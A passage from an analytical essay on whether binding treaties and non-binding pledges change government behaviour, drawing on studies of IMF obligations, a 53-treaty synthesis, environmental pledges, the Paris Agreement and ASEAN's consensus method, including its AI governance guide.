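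Von Stein responded with a statistical selection model adapted from the work of the economist James Heckman. It has separate equations for whether a state signs, whether a signatory restricts payments, and whether a non-signatory does. Let μ stand for the unmeasured influences that make a state more likely to sign, and ε for those that make it more likely to restrict payments. If μ and ε are unrelated, an ordinary comparison of signatories and non-signatories is sound. If they are negatively correlated, governments unusually willing to sign are also unusually unlikely to restrict payments, and an ordinary comparison would wrongly attribute some of their conduct to the treaty. On a scale from −1 to 1, she estimated the correlation at −0.53 for signatories and −0.34 for non-signatories, though the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

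After this correction, the obligation made a state 13 points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens out governments that would not comply. Qualifying takes enough effort to deter them, so markets can treat a signature as evidence that a government is likely to comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. Normally, only governments that intend to comply will accept the political burden of joining, but when circumstances change, a government that has staked its reputation should try harder to comply than one that hasn't. They also argued that a government which removes restrictions early so that it can sign safely is already responding to the treaty. Von Stein had anticipated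 this argument, pointing out that restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing, which would be odd if governments were trying to build a reputation.

Simmons and Hopkins also objected to the model itself, which depends on an assumption nobody can check about how the unmeasured influences are distributed. It also includes a variable marking the years after signature, which nearly identifies the signatories, since only they can have such years. In that situation the estimates do not settle on the right value however much data the researcher has. When they reran the model with the hidden correlations fixed at zero, which removes the correction for selection, the treaty's estimated effect in the first year after a restriction rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap between the two sides' results therefore came from other choices, above all how each had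 allowed for the passage of time.

They used matching, which compares each signatory with a non-signatory that closely resembles it. They took 66 states signing for the first time and looked at six years for each, from four years before signing to one year after. They then searched 1,634 six-year periods in which a state had not signed, for cases with the same record of restrictions over the first four years and similar values on many other measures. Two of these measures, openness to foreign capital and membership of the GATT, served as proxies for political will. Most non-signatories were very different from the signatories, and the researchers found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a 95 per cent confidence interval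 of 3.9 to 43.1 points.

That is decent evidence of some effect, but the comparison stops one year after signing, just before von Stein's figures show restrictions returning. Matching also can't detect whether a government has just decided to liberalise, and two governments with identical four-year records may differ in this. The IMF generally didn't let states sign while they still had restrictions, so good conduct around the time of signing was partly a condition of entry. The obligation probably restrained some governments for a year or two, by an uncertain amount, in addition to a good deal of screening.

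Both sides compared states that accepted the legal obligation with states that did not, so their results can't show what a public declaration of the same policy would have achieved. Simmons later explained why scholars expect a legal promise to do more than a non-binding one. Ratifying a treaty takes political effort at home, and breaking it suggests disrespect for law in general as well as for one rule. The political scientist Michael Tomz tested part of this in survey experiments, and found people much more likely to oppose a policy when he told them it violated international law. Simmons warned that such opinions don't easily translate into pressure at elections.

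If von Stein is right, a consensus declaration is weak because it doesn't separate the governments that will comply from those that won't. Any government can adopt it without giving up much, so the others learn little from seeing a rival do so. But the IMF screened states by requiring good conduct before entry, and a club without a treaty could do the same.

### Fifty-three treaties at once

Steven Hoffman, a scholar of global health law, led a 2022 synthesis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of all the quantitative evaluations his team could find of treaties among more than two countries. His co-author Mathieu Poirier said in an interview, Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, that the team searched about 24,000 records, found 224 relevant studies, and could pool the results of about 82, which covered 53 treaties.

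Researchers found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. They found no measurable effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, identifies the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as the worst performer. States that joined it had worse human rights practices and, oddly, more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggested that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

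The team also compared features of treaty design. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were associated with better results, while complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules were not. Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they contained enforcement provisions. One plausible reason is that trading partners can retaliate and investors can withdraw their money even if the treaty doesn't authorize it, and Downs would have counted both as enforcement.

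This counts against the managerial school, but not conclusively, because negotiators may add monitoring where they expect cheating. A monitored treaty on a hard problem can then look no better than an unmonitored treaty on an easy one. The pooling method also makes effect sizes hard to compare. To combine outcomes as different as child mortality and trade flows, the team converted every result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance. A small effect in a huge dataset can therefore score higher than a large effect in a small dataset.

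Two other results bear on non-binding norms. Treaties negotiated by a few countries tended to do better than treaties from large forums, perhaps because seeking consensus among many governments weakens the text. Effects were also larger when measured at signing than at ratification or once the treaty had legal force. Poirier and Hoffman took this to mean that the negotiations themselves, with the contacts and publicity they bring, may matter more than the legal process that follows. If so, a non-binding text negotiated with the same attention could have much of the same effect. Von Stein's IMF data suggest a less hopeful explanation, that states tend to sign when they have just changed their policies for other reasons.

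The synthesis shows that legal force by itself has a poor record outside trade and finance, but all 53 agreements were treaties, so it doesn't show how non-binding ones would have performed.

### Pledges that went further than treaties

Environmental policy comes closest to a direct comparison, because the same governments have sometimes made binding and non-binding commitments about the same problem. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998) contains detailed case studies, including one on North Sea pollution, of how governments carried out such commitments and whether the agreements changed behaviour in ways that helped solve the problem.

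The countries around the North Sea had binding agreements on marine pollution, but their ministers also issued non-binding declarations. Raustiala, drawing on the case studies, reported that the declarations were far more ambitious than the binding agreements. They called for percentage cuts in major pollutants, so it was easy to check which countries were on course. Scientists and officials reviewed each country's progress, often with ministers involved, and the pledges proved fairly effective. Governments later made binding some commitments they had at first been willing to make only in non-binding form.

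Something similar happened with nitrogen oxides, which contribute to acid rain. In 1988 European governments agreed a binding protocol that only froze emissions, and a smaller group of states added a non-binding pledge to cut theirs by 30 per cent. Raustiala judged that these states cut their emissions more than they would have without the pledge, and case studies found regulatory efforts that probably would not have occurred otherwise. He acknowledged that this depends heavily on guessing what would have happened without the pledge. The states that volunteered for the cut were also presumably the keenest to reduce emissions, so the selection effect again explains some of the difference.

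Governments tend to promise more in non-binding agreements because most of them care about their compliance records and leave themselves a margin for error in treaties. Suppose a government expects a new programme to cut emissions by between 10 and 40 per cent, most likely about 30. In a treaty it will promise close to 10, which it is almost sure to achieve, but in a declaration it may promise 30. If the programme then achieves 25, the government would have complied with the treaty and fallen short of the declaration, but the declaration would have given its officials a reason to keep going after they reached 10. Raustiala expected non-binding commitments to be most useful when governments are unsure what they can deliver, and cited the exchange-rate accords of the 1980s as another example. Non-binding texts are also quicker to draft, since lawyers spend less time on exceptions, and no legislature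 has to ratify them.

A target can be useful even when governments miss it. The political scientist Marc Levy, who studied Europe's acid rain agreements, compared them to a tote board, the display of betting at a racecourse, because everyone could see which governments had accepted a standard and which were falling short of it. Britain suffered little from acid rain, but British campaigners used the published targets to attack their government's policy, and their criticism helped to change it. Such pressure works only where critics can speak freely and the government has to listen. Raustiala therefore suggested that non-binding agreements may work best among liberal democracies, and only when reviews take place at a high enough political level to hold ministers' attention.

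Review also works better when someone can withhold money. In 1995 Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine reported their own failure to comply with the Montreal Protocol. The protocol's compliance committee had no direct power over them and only discussed plans for catching up. But the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that was paying part of their costs, decided to hold back new grants until the committee had approved those plans. Raustiala thought this decision was critical to the outcome. The treaty did not provide for it, so reviewers of a voluntary norm could gain the same influence if a donor cooperated.

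A non-binding text without these supports can pass almost unnoticed. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a voluntary code on hiring health workers from abroad, meant partly to stop rich countries draining poorer ones of nurses and doctors. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews with officials and other key informants in four rich countries, held eleven months after the code's adoption and again after four years. Both times, most said the code had brought no significant change in policy or regulation. The researchers suggested that the code may lack features successful agreements usually have, namely a match with governments' own interests, some penalty or pressure for departing from the text, and an organised lobby with the resources to push for it. Interviews are poor at detecting slow influence, but officials who can't remember a rule changing anything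 are unlikely to be understating its effect by much.

### Pledge and review

The largest current experiment with voluntary targets is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. The treaty requires each government to submit a national target and report on it, but not to meet it. Other countries then review the pledges and results, in the hope that comparison will encourage everyone to do more. The earlier Kyoto Protocol set binding national targets, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target.

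In economic theory, reviews of this kind should not change behaviour because they are cheap talk, meaning communication that costs nothing and commits nobody. But the economist Barrett (2015) noted in a lecture shortly before the Paris conference that people in earlier experiments had responded to approval and disapproval even when no money was involved. Rather than wait years for the agreement's results, which would have no counterfactual, he and a colleague tested the idea in a laboratory.

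*An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) describes a game in which players chose a target for their group, announced individual pledges, and then decided how much to contribute. In some groups, players could also review one another by expressing approval or disapproval. Review was more likely to affect targets and pledges than contributions, and even where it raised average contributions, the increase was relatively small.

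Other experimenters have had better results with a different version of the procedure. In a test based on a model by the economist Bård Harstad, published in 2021, pledge-and-review bargaining raised efficiency in every setting. The experimenters thought this was because people who were willing to cooperate if others did could find out, without risk, whether their partners would cooperate. Governments can rarely do this. For example, a state that has closed its coal mines cannot quickly reopen them if its neighbours turn out not to cooperate.

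The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual comparison of national climate targets with what the Paris goals require. The 2026 edition, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), concerns the new targets that about two thirds of countries have submitted:

| Cut in global emissions, compared with 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible | 18% | 45% |
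| New national targets, if governments meet them in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Even if every government meets its target, the targets will deliver at most a third of the cut needed by 2035. Governments agreed on an ambitious global temperature limit but made modest individual promises. The limit was easier to agree on because it didn't commit any particular government to a specific sacrifice.

The gap between promises and policies is smaller. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment published in November, projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. The latest round of targets did not lower the second figure. Adding governments' binding long-term targets, many of them for reaching net zero decades from now, lowers the projection to 2.1°C. Governments have promised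 more for years when others will be in office. Some near-term targets may require nothing beyond existing policies, since the tracker's method has to allow for targets weaker than what those policies would achieve.

Using current policies as the baseline, however, makes Paris look less effective than it may have been. If the agreement helped persuade a government to pass a renewable energy law in 2018, that law is now part of current policy and no longer counts as an effect of the pledge. UNEP reports evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, that solar and wind power have grown faster than even optimistic forecasts, and that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than analysts predicted ten years ago. Cheaper solar panels would have produced some of this without any agreement, and nobody can say with confidence how much of the rest is due to Paris. Still, the record resembles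 Barrett and Dannenberg's game in that governments have been more willing to adopt goals than to pay for meeting them.

### Who is in the samples

Few of the governments in these studies had to give up anything comparable to a lead in a strategic technology. In the first of Simmons and Hopkins's matched datasets, the signatories had an average income of about $2,000 per person at the start of the period. The IMF can pressure countries like these in ways it could not pressure the United States. The North Sea states were rich democracies cleaning up a sea they shared, and a government that cut more than its neighbours lost some money but not its security. In trade, a state that discovers cheating can restore its tariffs.

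The statistical methods also need more comparable cases than great-power politics provides. Matching requires a similar state that made no promise, and no state similar to the Soviet Union stayed out of the arms treaties. Adding more states to the sample doesn't necessarily help. Raustiala points out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires many of its members only to continue not developing nuclear weapons. An average over all members would mostly reflect these states, and the few that had arsenals or serious weapons programmes would barely affect it. A norm on frontier AI would have the same problem, since most of the governments adopting it have no frontier developers to restrain.

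## What has ASEAN's consensus method changed among its members?

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has made decisions by consensus since five governments founded it in 1967. Its members, now eleven, have used this method to promise one another lower tariffs, a common market, cleaner air and, in Myanmar's case, an end to violence against civilians. The method has stayed much the same while the promises have varied greatly in how much they require, so ASEAN allows a comparison that a pool of unrelated treaties does not. Members have handled legally binding and non-binding promises in much the same way.

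### Consultation, consensus and the Charter

ASEAN officials often describe their method with two Malay words, *musyawarah* for consultation and *mufakat* for consensus. They consult in private, drop or postpone whatever a member cannot accept, and bring only the rest to the formal meeting. The members also promise not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. The founders had good reason to want this. Indonesia had ended an undeclared war against Malaysia only a year before ASEAN's founding, and Singapore had separated from Malaysia in 1965 after a bitter quarrel.

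ASEAN had no constitution for its first forty years. Its members signed the *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* in 2007, and it entered into force in December 2008. The Charter gave ASEAN legal personality and turned its old habits into treaty law. It made consultation and consensus the "basic principle" of decision-making, and non-interference one of the principles on which members must act.

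Under the Charter, a serious breach goes to the Summit, the regular meeting of heads of government. The Summit also chooses how to proceed when members cannot reach consensus. But it normally works by consensus too, and no clause excludes the accused government, so a government can in principle block a decision about its own breach. The Charter also contains no power to suspend or expel a member. A group of elder statesmen had recommended expulsion for exceptional cases, but Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported in 2007 that the governments' drafters had left it out. Myanmar used this kind of veto in the week the leaders signed the Charter. Its military government had crushed protests led by monks two months before, and when it objected to a United Nations envoy briefing the leaders on the crackdown, the hosts cancelled the briefing.

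The Charter lets willing governments go ahead with an economic commitment while others wait, under a formula called ASEAN Minus X. All members must first agree to use the formula.

### Who checks

The legal scholar Chesterman (2015), in *From Community to Compliance?*, studied how ASEAN checks whether members keep their commitments. He distinguishes implementation (formal steps such as passing a law) from compliance in substance (conduct that matches the obligation). For most of its history ASEAN had few ways of checking either, and Chesterman suggests this was arguably because members had little interest in compliance at all. He quotes a former secretary-general who wrote in 1998 that ASEAN had "no power of enforcement, no judicial system".

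By a common estimate, ASEAN members have implemented only 30 per cent of their past obligations. The figure appears in a 2007 statement by Tommy Koh, Walter Woon and others, which Bernard, Phan and colleagues recount. Koh and Woon had helped negotiate the ASEAN Charter and were arguing for it, so they had some reason to make the past look bad, and such a round number is closer to an insider's impression than to a count. Still, it came from people who wanted ASEAN to succeed.

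Since then the members have accepted more monitoring, mostly of economic commitments. The secretary-general must now monitor how members carry out ASEAN agreements and report to the Summit. *Promoting Compliance* (Phan, 2014) describes how many instruments also rely on governments to report on themselves. Few staff are available to check those reports. Every member pays the same amount towards the secretariat's budget, so it cannot grow much beyond what the poorer members will pay. In 2011, income per person was about $49,000 in Singapore and $1,400 in Vietnam.

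### Dispute procedures without disputes

ASEAN has had formal ways to settle disputes since 1976, when its members signed the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation. The treaty provides for a High Council of foreign ministers that decides by consensus. Members have never officially activated the council, according to Fulcrum, a Singapore-based commentary site. The consensus rule is an obvious reason, because a government that expects to lose can block a decision.

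ASEAN's procedure for economic disputes has also gone unused, but consensus does not explain why. The members modelled their 2004 protocol for trade disputes on the WTO's, so the accused government had no veto, yet nobody ever filed a complaint. Sim (2020), in *ASEAN Further Enhances Its Dispute Settlement Mechanism*, blames flaws in the procedure and bureaucratic inertia, and thinks the lack of a credible system has undermined investors' confidence. The members signed a replacement in 2019.

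ASEAN governments are willing to sue one another. The Philippines took Thailand to the WTO in 2008 over its treatment of imported cigarettes, and Vietnam took Indonesia there in 2015 over steel. The Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore points out that both could have used ASEAN's 2004 dispute settlement protocol. The WTO had experienced judges, a body of past rulings and a large membership watching the result. The Philippines won its case in 2011, but it was still arguing with Thailand about compliance nine years later.

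The Charter requires the secretary-general to monitor whether members comply with the findings of ASEAN's dispute procedures. Members have not used these procedures, so there have been no findings to monitor. Making agreements binding has therefore added little here. A member injured by a breach of a treaty has a right to complain but does not use it, so it relies on private talks, as it would under a non-binding declaration.

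### Tariffs that members wanted to cut

In January 1992 the six countries then in ASEAN agreed to create a free trade area by cutting tariffs on most goods from one another to 5 per cent or less over fifteen years, starting in 1993. The agreement was binding, but Woon (2010) notes in *Dispute Settlement in ASEAN* that it gave only a vague assurance that members would designate a body to settle disputes if needed. Members adopted a dispute settlement procedure in 1996.

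The members did better than they had promised. They moved the deadline forward twice, to 2003 and then to 2002. By 2010 the six had abolished duties on about 99 per cent of product categories traded among themselves, and by 2018 the four countries that joined in the 1990s had done nearly as much. If the 30 per cent estimate is even roughly right, tariffs are a striking exception.

Monitoring was easy because governments publish their tariffs, and an exporter who is overcharged at the border finds out the same day and can complain to a ministry at home. Members also had some leverage over each other, because one that withdrew its tariff cuts could lose the cuts it enjoyed elsewhere.

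But much of the tariff reduction would probably have happened without the promise. Most members wanted to attract foreign manufacturers, which move components across several borders before a product is finished, and feared losing these firms to China. They were also cutting tariffs on goods from the rest of the world, partly under WTO agreements.

The economic stakes were modest too. The economists Chia Siow Yue and Michael Plummer, whose study appears in the ASEAN Integration Through Law Project's *Executive Summaries* (2017), estimated that a full single market would raise members' economic welfare by $69 billion, more than six times the estimated effect of the free trade area. By that estimate, the free trade area's tariff cuts were worth less than about $12 billion to a region that trades mostly with non-members.

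The promise constrained governments more in industries they wanted to protect, and members loosened it there. Malaysia had built up a national car maker, Proton, and in 2000 it won permission to delay cutting its car tariffs until 2005. The other members drew up a protocol that allowed such delays if the government negotiated compensation with those it harmed. When Malaysia did cut the tariffs, it raised excise duties on cars and gave its own makers relief from them. The managerial school would see a flexible regime that kept a reluctant member inside. This is also the kind of leeway Downs expected governments to leave themselves in trade rules.

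Between 2000 and 2015, ASEAN members' average tariff fell from 8.9 to 4.5 per cent, but the number of non-tariff measures, such as licences, labelling rules and technical standards, rose from about 1,600 to nearly 6,000. Many of these measures protect health or safety and would exist in any country that was getting richer. Others keep out competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart. Members had also promised to remove non-tariff barriers, but a government can defend a licensing rule more easily than a 40 per cent duty.

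### What the scorecard counted

In 2007 the leaders adopted a blueprint for an ASEAN Economic Community by 2015, with free movement of goods, services, investment and skilled labour. The secretariat tracked progress with a scorecard compiled largely from governments' own reports. The scorecard was more systematic than anything ASEAN had tried before and came close to the transparency that Chayes and Chayes recommended.

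The scorecard published in 2012 showed that members had completed 67.5 per cent of the measures due by the end of 2011. The rate was about 87 per cent for the first two years and 56 per cent for the next two, which fits Chia and Plummer's finding that implementation was slowing as members reached the harder measures. But by October 2015, two months before the deadline, ASEAN reported a rate of 92.7 per cent.

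Most of that improvement came from a change in what ASEAN counted. The high figure was based on a shorter list that prioritised some of the original commitments, and members had completed 469 of its 506 measures. On the full list of 611, they had completed 486, or 79.5 per cent. If all 506 were on the full list, members had completed only 17 of the 105 measures left out. Both figures were public, but speeches and press releases generally used the larger one.

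Neither percentage is much evidence of conduct. Small measures counted as much as large ones, and a measure could count as complete once governments had signed or ratified an agreement or issued the necessary rule. In Chesterman's terms, that is implementation, not compliance in substance. Skilled labour is the clearest example. Chia and Plummer list it among the areas where members had fully implemented their commitments, but members had agreed only to recognise qualifications in eight professions, including nursing, engineering and accountancy. A Filipino nurse still needed a work permit and usually a local licence to take a job in Bangkok, and the scorecard did not count how many nurses had moved.

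Like ASEAN, the European Community missed its deadline. Chia and Plummer point out that it had only half of its single market programme in place by its 1992 deadline, and just over three quarters two years later. But the European Commission could then take late member states to court, while ASEAN's secretariat could only publish the next scorecard.

ASEAN's cosmetics directive replaced ten national systems for approving products such as shampoo and make-up with one set of standards. The political scientist Jon Quah compared how Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Vietnam carried out the directive and ASEAN's programme against transnational crime. All five carried out the directive more effectively, according to a summary by the ASEAN Integration Through Law Project. The directive dealt with a single issue and needed few agencies, while the crime programme covered eight kinds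 of crime and needed the police, customs and many others to work together. This supports the managerial view that capacity and clear rules matter. But interests also differed, since cosmetics companies wanted a single standard and smugglers did not want better policing.

After their May 2026 summit, the members promised to do better with their plans for 2045. The chair's statement (ASEAN, 2026) calls for "clear, time-bound, and measurable actions", a mid-term review and transparent progress reporting. Completion figures for each country and measure would make poor progress harder to hide than a regional percentage would.

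### Haze

Almost every dry season, farmers and plantation companies in Indonesia use fire to clear land. When the fire reaches drained peat, it can burn underground for weeks, and the wind carries the smoke to Singapore, Malaysia and sometimes Thailand. After a disastrous season in 1997, ASEAN's members negotiated a treaty, the ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution, which they signed in 2002. Members must act to prevent and control fires, pass the necessary laws, and respond promptly when a neighbour affected by smoke asks for information. But the treaty contains no penalties, members settle disputes by negotiation, and foreign firefighters may enter a country only with its government's consent.

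The ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution entered into force in 2003 without Indonesia, the country whose conduct it was mainly meant to change. Indonesia ratified it in 2014, after all the other members.

Haze is a good test of what monitoring can do by itself. A regional meteorological centre in Singapore detects fires by satellite and publishes what it finds, so nobody has to rely on Indonesia's word. Chesterman counts haze among the few political questions members were willing to open to outside scrutiny. Neighbours also offered help, including aircraft and training. If the managerial school were right, haze should have eased steadily.

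ASEAN's haze agreement did not stop the haze. In June 2013 air pollution in Singapore reached the worst level ever recorded there. In 2015, months after Indonesia deposited its ratification, fires burned about 2.6 million hectares. The World Bank estimated that they cost Indonesia $16 billion, or nearly 2 per cent of its output. About 1.6 million hectares burned in 2019 and 1.2 million in 2023. The Centre for International Law's *ASEAN News Update July 2026* (2026) still had a separate heading for haze.

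Weather explains much of the variation in fires from year to year. The bad years of 1997, 2006, 2015, 2019 and 2023 were all unusually dry, and a run of wet years can make a policy look successful. But 2023 was a strong El Niño year, and the fires still burned less than half the area they had in 2015. By then Indonesia had stopped issuing new permits to clear primary forest and peatland, created an agency to restore drained peat, and taken some companies to court. Most of these steps came after the 2015 fires, which made hundreds of thousands of Indonesians ill and gave the government reason enough to act without an ASEAN agreement.

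ASEAN pressure may have had more influence on the ratification. Indonesia's president apologised publicly to Singapore and Malaysia in 2013, and parliament ratified the following year, after more than a decade of delay. Embarrassment in front of neighbours plausibly led the government to accept the obligation, but there is little sign that the obligation influenced the people lighting the fires. Companies and smallholders saved money by burning, and the provincial officials who were supposed to stop them often had reasons not to.

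Singapore stopped relying on the treaty alone. In 2014 it passed a law that lets it fine companies, including foreign ones, whose fires abroad pollute its air. During the 2015 haze, Singaporean supermarkets withdrew paper products made by a company under investigation. Like the detention of oil tankers in ports, these measures put pressure on firms with business to lose, and they did not require consensus among ASEAN members.

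### Myanmar

Myanmar's army seized power from the elected government in February 2021 and shot protesters. That April, ASEAN leaders met in Jakarta with the head of the junta and issued a non-binding Five-Point Consensus. It called for an immediate end to violence, dialogue among all parties, mediation by a special envoy of the ASEAN chair, humanitarian aid, and a visit by the envoy to meet everyone concerned. Within days the junta described the points as suggestions that it would consider once the country was stable.

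The Myanmar army's breach of the 2021 Five-Point Consensus is the clearest in ASEAN's record. The call for an immediate end to violence was unambiguous, and the army could have stopped the attacks it was carrying out. But the generals might have lost power by stopping, and perhaps their freedom. The enforcement school would have predicted the breach.

In October 2021 ASEAN kept the leader of Myanmar's junta out of that month's summit, a step its rules barely provided for. After the foreign ministers discussed whether he should attend, the chair announced that members had reached no consensus on letting a political representative of Myanmar come, and invited a "non-political" one instead. ASEAN usually needs consensus to act against a member, but here the members required consensus for the invitation, so Myanmar could not block the exclusion by objecting. In 2023 the leaders also decided that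 the Philippines would chair ASEAN in 2026 instead of Myanmar.

Taken together, these were real departures from non-interference, and the other members have kept them up for five years. The effect on Myanmar is much harder to find:

- In October 2025, in a review of the plan's implementation, ASEAN (2025) found no substantive progress.
- In January 2026, after the military had held an election, the Philippines said as chair that it would not recognise the vote, according to Mizzima's *New ASEAN chair Philippines declares non-recognition of Myanmar military election* (2026).
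- In May the leaders expressed deep concern about what Yang (2026), in *ASEAN reaffirms Five-Point Consensus*, reported as "minimal progress".
- In July Myanmar's new parliament passed a motion rejecting the plan. The Philippine foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, who is also the special envoy, replied that ASEAN stood behind it whether Myanmar rejected it or not, as VCCI's *ASEAN stands by Five-Point Consensus, pushes implementation on Myanmar* reported.

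On 15 November 2026 ASEAN's leaders concluded that Myanmar had failed to comply and its military and other armed groups were still attacking civilians. They extended the ban on Myanmar's leader and foreign minister attending summits until there is "meaningful progress", according to ABC News' *Southeast Asian leaders denounce violence in Myanmar* (2026). Career diplomats represented Myanmar in Manila.

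The same meeting also eased Myanmar's isolation. The New Indian Express' *ASEAN seeks 'calibrated engagement' with Myanmar* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed on "calibrated engagement" with the post-coup government, a phrase Thailand had promoted. CNA's *ASEAN keeps Myanmar restrictions but opens path to political return* (2026) added that the bloc appeared to endorse members' separate contacts with Myanmar. Thailand had already hosted an informal meeting between Myanmar's foreign minister and his ASEAN counterparts in July. In *ASEAN sets conditions for Myanmar's return to summit*, Lazaro told Millenas (2026) that the new method was "progress-based", with ASEAN watching how Myanmar deals with each issue in turn.

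On a generous reading, the ban worked slowly, and the military held its election partly to win back its seat. That is possible, since the generals plainly disliked being shut out, but they also wanted recognition from China, India and Russia, and a civilian face for their rule at home. China brokered the truces that paused fighting in the north-east, near its border. The humanitarian point has gone further than the rest of the plan, but it also requires the least from the army. ASEAN's disaster agency has delivered aid, and in May 2026 ASEAN praised it for continuing.

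The penalty was small relative to the stakes. The generals lost prestige from the ban, but trade continued and Thailand kept buying Myanmar's natural gas. A group that needs consensus can agree to withhold an invitation more easily than revenue, because its members have very different interests in the country concerned.

### What consensus has achieved

Defenders of the method would say this is the wrong standard, and they have a good case. ASEAN's members include a communist state, an absolute monarchy, several democracies and a military-backed government. In 1967 few people expected the group to keep meeting. Vietnam joined in 1995, even though it had fought in Cambodia throughout the 1980s while ASEAN led the diplomatic campaign against it. A stricter organisation would probably have been smaller, and might have lost members after its first serious judgment against one of them.

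Trust of this kind has sometimes had practical results. When Cyclone Nargis killed well over 100,000 people in Myanmar in 2008, the junta kept out most foreign relief workers, but it then accepted an operation led jointly by ASEAN and the UN. ASEAN's norm of non-interference allowed the generals to believe that it would not use the relief effort to topple them. Enforcement theorists explain little about cases like this, in which a government cooperated because it did not feel threatened.

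ASEAN's record on peace among its members is more mixed than it was. For decades, its defenders could say that members had never fought a full-scale war against one another. In July 2025, Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days along their border, killing dozens of people and displacing hundreds of thousands. Malaysia hosted the ceasefire talks as ASEAN chair, but the United States had also threatened to halt trade negotiations with both countries. Fighting broke out again in December.

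The four promises differ in ways that help to explain their results:

| Promise | Form | Who could see a breach | What a breach would gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff cuts | Treaty | Exporters, at once | Protection for a few industries | Nearly complete, with delays for sensitive goods |
| Economic Community | Declaration, with treaties under it | Mainly the government itself | Protection for many industries | High reported completion, less change for firms |
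| Haze | Treaty | Neighbours, by satellite | Cheap land clearing | Repeated severe fires |
| Five-Point Consensus | Declaration | Everyone | Staying in power | Open breach for five years |

Whether members signed a treaty predicts little about the result, because the treaties include both the best result and one of the worst. Making a breach visible was not enough to prevent it either, as haze and Myanmar were the easiest failures to see. The results follow most closely what a government or its powerful supporters would gain from a breach, and what others were ready to withhold in return. Consensus supplied a timetable and common standards where members' interests already aligned, and may have brought forward cuts that they would otherwise have made later. When interests conflicted, members kept discussing the breach, sometimes for decades. Four cases cannot prove a rule, and other people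 might choose different ones, such as members' restraint towards one another in the South China Sea, though that case raises separate questions because China is not a member.

### The AI Guide

ASEAN's first common text on AI was the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which its digital ministers released in February 2024. It is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that design, develop or deploy AI for commercial use. The Guide recommends that they set up internal oversight, decide how closely people need to supervise a system based on how likely and how severe a mistake would be, and consider seven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability. It does not cover military uses.

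Much of the Guide comes from Singapore. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019, covers the same four areas: internal governance, human involvement, operations management and communication with the people affected. Singapore therefore had nothing to change. The same was true in 2025, when the ministers added a supplement on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Its recommendations, which include incident reporting, third-party testing and ways to show where content came from, closely follow a framework Singapore had issued in May 2024.

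The Guide could in principle have had a larger effect on the other members, because most had few AI rules of their own. Indonesia had issued an ethics circular two months before the Guide appeared. Malaysia published voluntary national guidelines in September 2024. Like the Guide, they contain seven principles, but they build on a roadmap Malaysia adopted in 2021. The timing and resemblance suggest some influence, but the same principles also appear in texts by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and UNESCO, so a ministry could have written much the same list without the Guide. Eighteen months after the Guide appeared, Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025), in *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way*, still thought that ASEAN needed to harmonise its members' approaches to avoid friction between national strategies. They also found gaps in basics such as national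 plans for managing AI risks.

Vietnam provides the best evidence because it went furthest toward binding rules. Its National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems by risk and puts legal duties on the companies that supply or deploy the riskier ones. The Guide also recommends assessing risk, but it leaves the assessment to companies and attaches no duties to the outcome. Vietnam's law is much closer to the European Union's AI Act. Vietnamese statutes formally rest on the constitution, so the absence of a reference to ASEAN would prove little. The law's content is better evidence, because Vietnam wanted binding rules and looked outside the region for a model when the regional text had none.

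The Guide may still have prepared the ground for firmer commitments by giving officials a shared vocabulary and regular meetings, as transformationalists hope soft beginnings will. ASEAN has since built on it with a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030, which proposes steps for governments at different stages of readiness. In October 2025, under Malaysia's chairmanship, ASEAN leaders endorsed an AI Safety Network to share research and expertise. The network can help ministries that lack specialists, and the managerial school expects such shortages to matter in a region with such unequal resources. But it has no authority to inspect companies or judge governments.

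ASEAN has also moved towards binding rules. On 14 November 2026, after three years of negotiation, its members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila. According to *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026), it is the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, and its common rules cover data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It enters into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027.

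The agreement uses a version of the Minus X idea. Countries that are ready can start on a project and the rest can join later, so that, as Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, put it, ASEAN does not advance at the pace of its slowest member. The first projects he named were digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, but not AI. All three resemble the cosmetics directive, because companies want a common standard and a government gains little by departing from it.

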